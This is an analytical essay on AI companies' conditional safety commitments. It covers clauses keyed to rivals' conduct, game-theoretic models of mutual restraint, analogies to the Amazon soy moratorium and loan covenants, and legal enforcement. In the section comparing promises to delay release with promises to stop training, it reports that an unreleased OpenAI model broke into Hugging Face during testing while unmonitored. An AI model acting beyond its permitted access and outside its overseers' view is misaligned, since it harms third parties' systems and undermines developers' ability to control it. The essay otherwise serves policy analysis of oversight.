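Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pledge to pause was that pausing alone would let less careful companies pull ahead. A conditional commitment seems to suit this problem, because a company can promise to be careful as long as its rivals are. AI companies have made such promises since 2023, mostly in footnotes and appendices, and the promises differ a good deal in how far they let a company relax its own precautions when a rival is careless.

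### What a careless rival excuses

| Policy | What rivals have to do | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A bad actor is so reckless that a global catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its rules substantially, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
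| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards on four conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026: Anthropic leads | No rival will soon have a "highly capable" model | Must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while its lead lasts |
| Anthropic, July 2026: rivals are careful | Every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make that strong argument | Must match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary |
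| Anthropic, July 2026: a rival has a better safeguard | The safeguard is much better, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

In 2023 Anthropic rejected the argument from marginal risk. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, and that thinking otherwise would invite a race to the bottom. Its example of an emergency that could justify an exception was a rogue state, and AI had to be useful for defending against it, so a competitor with a weak filter would not have qualified.

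Thirteen months later Anthropic adopted a clause based on the argument it had rejected, that if a rival was already endangering the world, Anthropic's own models would add little to the risk. The clause set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower its safeguards, and it could apply even if the rival was only on track to create that danger.

OpenAI's clause is narrower. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions for adjusting the company's requirements. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the danger has changed, admit publicly that it is making the adjustment, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

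The last condition sets a minimum, though it can be a low one. Suppose OpenAI's filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stops 50%. OpenAI could weaken its filter to 51% if it judged that anyone it stopped blocking would have used the rival's model anyway. But if two companies both had this clause, neither could use it to undercut the other. Both would weaken their safeguards only if a third company without the clause did so first.

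When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A careless rival could therefore make a weak safeguard look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything. OpenAI could answer that the clause covers any real reduction in safeguards, but its framework does not define what counts as one.

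### Who has to be careful first

Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were lax. Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite reversed this. Anthropic now starts from more moderate safeguards and promises stricter ones only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

The reversal matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that it is ahead or "strong evidence" that all the relevant competitors are careful, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. If it has three such competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to prove that it is careful, the chance that all three can is 51%. If two are careful and one is not, neither promise to delay applies.

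The promise to use a lead for safety is also limited by the length of the lead. If Anthropic were five months ahead and its safeguards needed eight more months, it would have to wait five months at most.

Both promises cover only highly capable models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, so the promises may soon apply for the first time. Anthropic would struggle to show that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are building models of similar strength.

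Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Having this in writing is useful, but it does not oblige Anthropic to pause. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals pose a danger anyway, it must publish what it knows about those rivals and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic changed its starting point because it feared a future in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections. In July 2026 it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

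### Two companies and a finished model

Companies A and B have each finished a model and must decide whether to hold it back until better safeguards are ready. Each number is one company's revenue plus its share of the benefit from avoiding an accident.

| | B holds back | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8 each | A gets 0, B gets 6 or 10 |
| **A ships** | A gets 6 or 10, B gets 0 | 4 each |

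If shipping alone earns 6, each company wants to do whatever the other does. When B holds back, A earns 8 if it also holds back and 6 if it ships. When B ships, A earns 4 if it also ships and nothing if it holds back. "I will if you will" works well here, because neither company wants to break the deal once it believes the other will keep it.

Holding back is better for A if the chance that B also holds back is more than two thirds. If p is that chance, A expects 8p from holding back and 6p + 4(1 − p) from shipping. If there are three rivals who decide independently, and all of them have to hold back, A needs to be at least 87% sure of each one.

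What each company does by default can decide the outcome. If two companies hold back unless they see the other ship, they get 8 each and have no reason to change. If they instead ship unless they have proof that the other is holding back, they get 4 each. But against a rival that always ships, a company that holds back by default gets nothing until it notices, while one that ships by default gets 4. Anthropic moved from holding back by default towards shipping by default, which makes sense if it is less than two thirds sure that its rivals will hold back. If its rivals reason the same way, they may all ship when they would rather have held back.

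If shipping alone earns 10, each company does better by shipping, whatever the other does. B would like A to promise restraint, and would then ship anyway. The deal can survive only if A can detect a breach and respond before the breach becomes profitable. Suppose the numbers are annual earnings, and A needs three months to notice that B has shipped and to ship its own model. B earns at a rate of 10 for three months and 4 for the other nine, a total of 5.5, which is less than the 8 it would have earned by keeping the deal. The breach is profitable only if A takes more than eight months to respond.

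The prospect of future deals can also lead B to keep its promise. If a breach ends cooperation for good, B gains 2 once and loses 4 in every later period. With d again as the weight on the next period, B keeps the deal if 4d/(1 − d) is at least 2, which requires a d of only one third or more. But if shipping alone earned 30, because the first company to ship might win the whole market, d would have to be about 0.85. A company that gave the race a 50% chance of ending before the next period would then break the deal, because its d could be at most 0.5.

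These numbers suggest that promises to delay a release are easier to sustain than promises to stop training. Rivals see a release the day it happens and can respond within days if they have a finished model, whereas training happens in private and a company that has actually stopped needs months to catch up. Private use of a model is also hard to see. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Rivals have little chance of checking activity that the company itself can miss.

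### Rivals that would welcome a pause

Karnofsky thinks examples like this one describe the wrong situation, because he does not see the race to build powerful AI as mainly a coordination problem. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, and that the pause would probably help them recruit staff and raise money.

Suppose B is such a company. It is behind, and a joint pause would keep it there, so holding back together is worth only 3 to B instead of 8. B then ships regardless of what A does. A cannot deter B by threatening to ship as well, because B gets 4 when both ship, which is more than the 3 it gets from the pause. No conditional promise from A will change B's mind, however well A can monitor B. Somebody, perhaps a legislature or a large customer, would have to make shipping worse for B or holding back better.

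Karnofsky has not named the companies he means, so outsiders can't easily check his claim. He expects Anthropic's promises about competitors to have little effect, good or bad, because it is so hard to know how well rivals protect their models or what those models can do. But he thinks the promises could help if companies with strong safety evidence published it or shared it privately with each other.

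Williams and Freund, on the other side, argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to deal with the collective problem. A company that gives up revenue is more convincing than one that publishes a report. This argument does not depend on rivals reciprocating, because the signal could persuade governments to restrain them. Karnofsky answers that governments listen more to a company that is winning, since nobody can accuse the leader of wanting to stop because it is behind. That is a good reason not to fall far back, but a company with a few months' lead would not lose it by pausing for a few months.

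OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 provide a small test. The following month, the heads of several rivals publicly supported slowing down, which companies would not do if they saw the pauses only as an opportunity. But they gave up nothing by voicing support, and nothing they said then obliged them to wait for OpenAI.

### The soy traders' agreement

Companies have made joint promises of restraint in other industries. In 2006 Greenpeace published an investigation that linked soy from newly cleared Amazon land to chicken sold by McDonald's in Europe. McDonald's and other buyers pressed their suppliers, and that July the main soy traders in Brazil, including Cargill and Bunge, agreed not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared from then on. They later moved the cut-off date of this agreement, known as the Amazon Soy Moratorium, to July 2008.

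Any trader could have profited by buying soy the others refused, so the traders needed a way to detect cheating. Analysts used satellite images to check whether farmers had planted soy on deforested land. The traders received a list of the offending farms and had to stop buying from them, and auditors checked their purchases. Environmental groups sat on the committee that ran the system, so outsiders helped judge whether the traders complied. Because the traders bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon, an excluded farmer had few other customers. Until 2016 the traders renewed the agreement every year or two, so each had regular chances to leave if others cheated.

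Heilmayr and colleagues (2020) estimated the moratorium's effect on clearing in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*. Deforestation in the Amazon was falling anyway because of new government policies, so comparing only the years before and after 2006 would overstate that effect. The researchers instead compared how deforestation changed after the agreement on land suitable and unsuitable for soy. They then made the same comparison in the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna that the agreement did not cover. Suppose clearing fell by 2 percentage points more on soy-suitable land than on other land in the Amazon, and by 1.3 points more in the Cerrado. The moratorium's estimated effect would be the difference, 0.7 points.

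The soy moratorium reduced deforestation by an estimated 0.66 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.32. Over ten years, that amounted to about 18,000 square kilometres of forest saved, give or take 9,000. If the moratorium pushed some soy farmers to clear land in the Cerrado instead, the estimate is too high. Even so, this is stronger evidence that a voluntary promise changed behaviour than any of the studies of single-company climate pledges.

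Heilmayr and colleagues concluded that the traders' moratorium depended on the government's satellite monitoring and its public register of rural properties. Without these, the traders could not have known whose farm a clearing was on.

Farmers resented the agreement because Brazilian law lets landowners clear up to a fifth of their property in the Amazon forest, but the traders refused soy even from land cleared legally. In October 2024 the state of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy producer, passed a law to withdraw tax benefits from companies that joined agreements stricter than national law. A Supreme Court judge suspended the law, then ruled in 2025 that it could take effect in January 2026. Reuters reported that soy traders had received about 4.7 billion reais in these benefits between 2019 and 2024.

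In August 2025, investigators at Brazil's competition authority also ordered the traders to suspend the moratorium and opened a case against them as a suspected buyers' cartel. The authority's tribunal later postponed the suspension until January 2026, and a Supreme Court judge froze the proceedings in November 2025. Days after the tax law took effect, the trade association representing the largest traders announced it was leaving the moratorium. The competition case was on hold by then, so the tax benefits were probably the more immediate reason.

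The agreement lasted more than 19 years, including periods when soy was very profitable. It broke down because a government made restraint more expensive, not because one trader cheated and the rest followed. The same thing can happen in the two-company example. If shipping alone earns 6 and the state takes 3 from any company that holds back, joint restraint earns each company only 5. Each then prefers to ship, even if it fully trusts the other to hold back.

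### The banks' net zero alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted about four and a half years. It began in April 2021 with 43 banks, under the United Nations Environment Programme, and grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets, which each bank chose within common guidelines. Unlike the soy traders, the banks had no shared list of customers to refuse, and a polluting company that lost one lender could often find another, including among the members.

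Republican politicians in the United States accused the banks of boycotting oil and gas companies, and some state attorneys general investigated them. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and within about a month the rest of the six largest US banks had left too. Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's temperature goal, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. In October the members voted to close the alliance.

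The US banks left the alliance under political pressure at home, and their departure gave banks that faced much less of that pressure a reason to leave too. Barclays explained that with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans.

A bank can leave an alliance and still keep its own targets, so the closure does not show that every bank lent more to polluters. Studies disagree about whether banks' climate commitments had reduced such lending. If they had not, the alliance's promise was easy to abandon because it had required little of the banks.

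The soy traders' promise was easier to check, covered most of its market, and excluded offenders, and it lasted about four times as long. But the two industries faced different politics, and monitoring did not protect either agreement once governments began to penalise membership.

### Other AI companies after February 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that companies had retreated from earlier commitments. This could be partly imitation of Anthropic, as Williams and Freund had feared. AI companies copy each other's policies. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that two of its new safety reports paralleled Anthropic's, and it added its clause about rivals six months after Anthropic broadened its own.

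OpenAI is the clearest case, but the evidence from it is mixed. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the document no longer suited the systems it was building. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

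OpenAI's practices became stricter over the same period. Constantin reported that the new monitoring, which should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, was now mandatory for an important stage of training on OpenAI's most capable models. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI concluded under the existing framework that Astra met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

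There is little evidence so far that Anthropic's rewrite led OpenAI to protect its models less. OpenAI attributed the rewrite of its own framework to Astra and the Hugging Face incident, not to anything Anthropic did. In 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and it announced the rewrite only after finding that Astra might have reached that level. Until OpenAI publishes a replacement, outsiders can't tell whether the new framework will be weaker.

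OpenAI's monitoring may test Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards, if the monitoring proves much more effective than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at a similar cost. Anthropic already had a goal of keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development and having AI search them for problems, so it is hard to tell how much any progress would be due to OpenAI's example.

### The September 2026 call for a slowdown

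In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). For the first time, the heads of most of the leading American developers said publicly that they would prefer a slower race. In the two-company example, this is like each company announcing that it would prefer both to hold back.

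Almost immediately, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argued that the leaders' public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

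The subscribers may find it hard to show that executives who made similar public statements had agreed to do anything. US law generally lets a company slow down on its own, but forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Conditional promises don't fit clearly into either category. The more precisely a company states what it will do if its rivals do the same, the more useful the promise is for coordination, and the more it resembles an offer to make a deal. American regulators have acted against such offers. In 2010 U-Haul settled charges that it had invited a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors.

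The legal risk could weaken restraint even if the subscribers lose, because company lawyers may advise against the private exchanges of evidence that Karnofsky hoped for. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance on sharing test results and safety methods would remove some of that risk, though it might not cover an agreement to delay products.

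Companies have gone further in giving outsiders access. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. This could be one company matching another, and outsiders working inside several companies could eventually tell each whether the others were keeping a deal. But the two arrangements are not equal. Altman had said that he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

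By early December the call had not produced a published agreement to slow down. Anthropic has delayed its latest training, but it is too soon to know whether rivals will also wait or use the time to catch up. If they wait, that will count against Karnofsky's claim, at least for short delays.

Amodei has turned to legislation instead. In November he proposed requiring the most advanced developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules to protect it from competitors. With a compulsory wait, American companies would not have to trust each other, because none of them could legally go ahead alone. But the rule would not bind a Chinese developer, and a company two months ahead of one could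 lose its whole lead while it waited.

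## Who can waive a promise and who can punish a breach

Amodei's proposed wait would bind a company because the company could not waive it. On the third view of safety commitments, who can waive a promise matters more than how the company words it.

Suppose the company with the unfinished filter needs an outside committee's consent to release its model early. The committee can consent whenever it likes, so the rule is far from absolute. But the managers have to show their test results and explain why they can't wait three months, and the committee might agree only if they first limit the model to a few hundred vetted laboratories. The promise would then have changed what the company did, even though the committee waived it. If the managers could waive it themselves, they would not have to offer anything in return.

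Companies make promises like this to banks all the time, and economists have measured what happens when they break them.

### Promises to a lender

A loan covenant is a promise a borrower makes in addition to repaying the loan, such as keeping its net worth above a set level. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can demand all the money back at once, even if the borrower has never missed a payment. Lenders rarely do this, but they can use the threat to bargain.

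These agreements look weak if judged by how often they change. In *Renegotiation of financial contracts*, Roberts and Sufi (2009) followed 1,000 loan agreements between US companies and their lenders. In over 90% of those meant to last more than a year, the two sides changed the amount, interest or length of the loan before it ended. Fewer than 18% of these renegotiations were related to a broken covenant or a missed payment. Roberts finds in *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, about once every nine months.

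Breaches are common, and lenders often forgive them. *Control Rights and Capital Structure* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) found that more than a quarter of listed US companies reported breaking a financial covenant between 1996 and 2005. The researchers read the filings of 500 companies that had just reported a breach. Of these, 63% reported a waiver and mentioned no further action by the lender. In 32% of cases the lender took action, most often by cutting the amount the company could borrow.

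Yet companies behave differently after a breach. *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) uses regression discontinuity, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. Suppose a borrower has promised to keep its net worth above $100 million. A company with $99 million is in much the same condition as one with $101 million, but only the first has broken its promise. If only that company then cuts its investment, the breach is the likely reason.

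Researchers studied loans to US companies between 1994 and 2005. Among companies that had promised to keep enough short-term assets to cover their short-term debts, investment averaged 8.6% of capital per quarter in the two years before a breach and 5.1% in the year after. Much of that drop was probably because companies in trouble have fewer good investments to make. After accounting for each company's condition and its distance from the limit, the researchers found that the breach itself lowered investment by about 1% of capital per quarter, or 13% of the earlier level. The result was nearly the same when they included only companies close to the limit.

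The size of the fall depended on the lender. Investment dropped by 1.7% of capital at companies that had never dealt with their lender before, and by only 0.2% at those with a long relationship. It dropped by 2.3% where there was a single lender and by 0.3% where there was a large group. A company could still change its plans after a waiver, and a count of waivers would miss such changes. Chart House, a restaurant company, told investors in 2003 that its lenders had waived two breaches and that it was postponing major remodelling while talks with them continued.

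Borrowing also fell. Roberts and Sufi found that within two quarters of a breach, companies went from adding debt worth 0.8% of their assets each quarter to cutting debt by 0.25% of assets. Only 4% left their lender in that time, presumably because nobody else would offer better terms. Lenders also seem to influence who runs the company. Chicago Booth's *Lenders in Charge* reports that the annual chance of a chief executive being forced out rose from about 1.5% before a breach to 8% after it.

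Chava and Roberts warn that investing less does not necessarily mean investing better. Outsiders who hold control over a company use it for their own aims. A lender, for example, wants its money back and may stop a project that would have been good for everyone else.

An outsider with the power to act may also choose not to. *Lender Forbearance* (Bird, Ertan and colleagues, 2020) estimated that lenders enforce only about 11% of breaches. That is lower than the 32% in Roberts and Sufi's sample, partly because Bird and colleagues calculated breaches from companies' accounts, which picks up many that companies never reported. This method probably also picks up some false breaches, since covenants often use their own accounting definitions. Lenders enforced less often when the borrower could easily get money elsewhere or when more lenders had to agree. An AI company that a government badly wants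 to keep in the country resembles a borrower with plenty of other offers.

One finding complicates the third view. Some riskier loans have covenants that leave the owners in control and only forbid certain steps, such as taking on more debt, once the company crosses a limit. Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli (2023), in *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*, found that investment still fell suddenly when companies crossed the limit. So a covenant's wording can strongly affect what a company does without anyone taking over the decision, although a lender can still go to court if the borrower ignores the covenant.

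### Staying just inside the limit

If companies did nothing to avoid breaches, we would expect about as many companies just inside a covenant's limit as just outside it. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, tested this on a large database of loans and found clear support for the idea that managers act to stay inside. They say lenders set covenants tightly and use them as "trip wires".

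Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the test and extended it to 2019. The pattern held overall, but not for the most common covenant, which limits debt relative to earnings. Managers may find some figures easier to change than others.

A company can stay within a loan covenant's limit by changing its business or its accounts. Roberts and Sufi doubt that borrowers can often fool a bank with their accounts, because loan contracts spell out how to calculate each figure, finance chiefs have to submit regular reports, and the company will want to borrow again. They think managers are more likely to change the business, for example by cutting investment, in which case the covenant has constrained the company without a breach.

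AI companies have more freedom than borrowers to change the measures they are judged by. Anthropic changed its definition of dramatic acceleration a week before it had to judge its models. A borrower that wanted to redefine net worth a week before the end of the quarter would need the bank's agreement. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but it didn't have to persuade anyone with the power to refuse.

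### Investors without a trip wire

Shareholders can also pressure a company, though they usually have no specific promise to enforce. Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors, began in December 2017 to press the world's largest corporate polluters to act on climate change. By 2023 it had more than 700 members, who together owned on average 19.5% of each target company.

Hastreiter (2025), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, used difference-in-differences to compare the targeted companies with other large polluters in the same industries. Hastreiter found no clear effect on how much the targeted companies disclosed about climate or on their emissions per unit of output, such as a tonne of steel. The study also did not find an effect on their goals for 2025.

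Their distant goals did become more ambitious. Relative to the comparison companies, their planned emissions per unit fell by about two-thirds of a standard deviation for 2050 and by less than a third of one for 2035. A standard deviation here is a typical gap between a company and its industry's average.

Even this may overstate what the investors achieved. They took their first 100 companies from a ranking of emissions, so a company's willingness to cooperate did not affect whether it was chosen. They picked another 61 themselves, partly from what they knew about the companies. The effect came mostly from this second group, which may have been planning better targets anyway. Owning a larger share of a company did not clearly give the coalition more influence over it.

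The contrast with lenders is sharp, but the two cases differ in more than enforcement. A company can postpone a restaurant refit in a week, while a steelmaker needs years to replace a furnace. The coalition also explicitly demanded emissions cuts only in 2023, after Hastreiter's emissions data end. Before that it had asked for targets and got some. Still, a lender knows exactly when a borrower has crossed the line and what it may do next, while an investor who dislikes a company's progress can complain, vote or sell.

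### Who has to agree at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the safety policy, normally decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if the decision rests largely on marginal risk, Anthropic requires both the board and the trust to approve the report.

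This puts the check where a company is most likely to fool itself. But the managers write the report and can avoid the vote by arguing that the risk is low in itself, so they have a reason to prefer that more reassuring argument.

The trust also has less power over the policy than over a single report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". So the trust can refuse to approve a report, but it can't stop the board from then removing the need for its approval. It could respond by replacing directors, since it elects most of them, but that would take time.

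Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its share sale set out who controls the company, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The company has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only one. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share held by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. The founders lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

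*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this structure could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, while concentrating authority in a small group. Both points seem right. Public shareholders can't make Anthropic rush a release, nor could an investor coalition like Climate Action 100+ make it delay one. The trustees are the only people in this structure who can say no and are not managers or founders.

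Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported that Anthropic's filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned billions. The owners of the computers it leases can sue if it stops paying, but nobody could have sued over its pledge to pause. Its most binding commitments therefore push it to earn more, sooner.

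The terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring give a committee of the nonprofit a similar power to refuse, and two attorneys general can enforce those terms.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can punish a breach only if they learn of it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members employee-like access and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Under the arrangement it announced, Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

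OpenAI's agreements, announced the following month, cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal if the finding concerns a model about to be released.

Comparing the evaluators to bank examiners overstates their power. An examiner who finds a serious problem reports to an agency that can order the bank to fix it. METR can tell the public, which can object but can't order a company to fix the problem.

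Anthropic's formal reviews of its Risk Reports have the same limit. The company must get an outside review if a report covers a model above its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Apart from confidential details, they can publish whatever they like, including complaints about how the company treated them. But Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, and doesn't yet promise to wait for them before it decides.

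Publicity can still have an effect. A manager who knows that METR will see the private test results has less to gain from a flattering summary. Evidence from inside a company would also help anyone who does have the power to act, such as the trust, a court or a regulator.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turns some published promises into legal duties. It applies in full to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must follow the safety framework it publishes. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's rules.

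In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still show that it meets the duties.

| | Following the framework | Changing it | Misreporting | Largest fine |
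|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | A legal duty | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days | Illegal if materially false or misleading, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | A legal duty from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
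| **EU, AI Act and code** | Signatories agree to carry it out, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable | Record what changed and why, and send it to regulators within five working days | Fines for giving regulators incorrect or misleading information | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these rules stops a company from weakening its framework. If xAI had broken its limit on lying after SB 53 took effect, it would have risked a fine, but probably not if it had first published a looser limit with an explanation. The law makes it riskier for a company to quietly reinterpret a commitment, but openly repealing one is about as easy as before.

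The fines are small next to the sums at stake. If the company with the unfinished filter has no other revenue, 3% of a year's revenue is $36 million, compared with the $300 million it would lose by waiting. In the earlier model of breach costs, a fine of that size stops only the least lucrative releases. But the European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is the closest thing in AI law to a lender's right to demand its money back. Losing the European market could cost the company far more than the fine.

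Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026, and New York's law is not yet in force. In an early test of California's SB 53, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The watchdog argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model misbehaving, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

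Only California's attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, so the Midas Project could complain but not sue. Because of the law, OpenAI no longer has the final say on what its own framework means. A court could in principle disagree with the company, provided the attorney general thinks the case is worth bringing.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. This may matter more than the fine, because staff are most likely to know that a company has skipped a test.

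### Misleading investors

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Under US securities law, people who bought shares in the offering have to prove only that the prospectus contained an important falsehood or omission, not that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

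Investor lawsuits over safety promises have worked before. In 2010 an explosion at a mine owned by Massey Energy killed 29 miners. Investors sued, arguing that the company had misled them about its safety record. A judge let the case go ahead in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey later agreed to pay $265 million, which is 265 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

Vague promises carry less legal risk for a company. In 2017 an appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard investors brought after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because the court considered the code a statement of aspirations. A judge might see Anthropic's roadmap goals the same way, since Anthropic says they are not hard commitments. A false statement of fact, such as a claim that a filter was running on a certain date when it wasn't, would be much harder to excuse.

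Fear of such suits may already have affected what Anthropic discloses. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had reached its threshold for accelerating AI research, as we would expect if lawyers had prompted the disclosure more than the safety policy did.

But investors sue over money they have lost. If Anthropic broke a safety promise and its shares rose, they would have little to claim, even if the breach endangered other people. The company can also protect itself by warning that its policies may change. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors for failing to weigh the public benefit, if together they own at least 2% of the company or $2 million of its stock. They would find it hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

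### Whether penalties make companies promise less

If breaking a promise brings a fine, a sensible lawyer will advise the company to promise less. Suppose a company makes ten safety promises that nobody can enforce, and keeps six of them. If breaking them became illegal, it might make only five and keep them all. The public would then be worse off, especially if the company dropped the five most demanding promises, but it would be better off if the company made eight and kept them all. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the factual question of how much less companies would promise.

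OpenAI and Anthropic's separate legal frameworks are signs of a retreat in their written commitments. Anthropic explains in its policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 elsewhere. But both companies kept their more ambitious voluntary documents. So far the law seems to have added a less demanding but enforceable set of promises to the old ones, which is disappointing but not harmful.

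Separating the documents doesn't remove all the legal risk. SB 53 bans companies from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. OpenAI may have no legal duty to keep a promise that appears only in its Preparedness Framework, but it would still face legal risk if it broke that promise and claimed to have kept it.

Lawmakers can limit how far companies weaken their safety commitments by deciding what a framework must contain. The EU code specifies more of this content than SB 53, which lets companies choose most of their own standards. The New York legislature's original bill went further and would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its developer had promised, but amendments removed that ban.

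Borrowers accept covenants because lenders offer something in return. *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment* (Adler, 2025) estimates from an economic model that covenants let companies invest 4.7% more in total than they could without covenants, even though avoiding breaches is costly. AI companies get no comparable reward for an enforceable promise. A government could offer such a reward, for example by buying only from developers that accept outside enforcement.

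A lender can also risk setting a tight limit because it can waive the limit if it turns out to make no sense. If an outside body had been able to grant exceptions, Anthropic could have kept its pledge to pause and asked for an exception, perhaps offering better security in return. Karnofsky's worry about unfair reviewers would still apply. Lenders have good reason to be lenient, since they may lose money if a borrower collapses, but a regulator who would be blamed for an accident and not for a needless delay might refuse too often.
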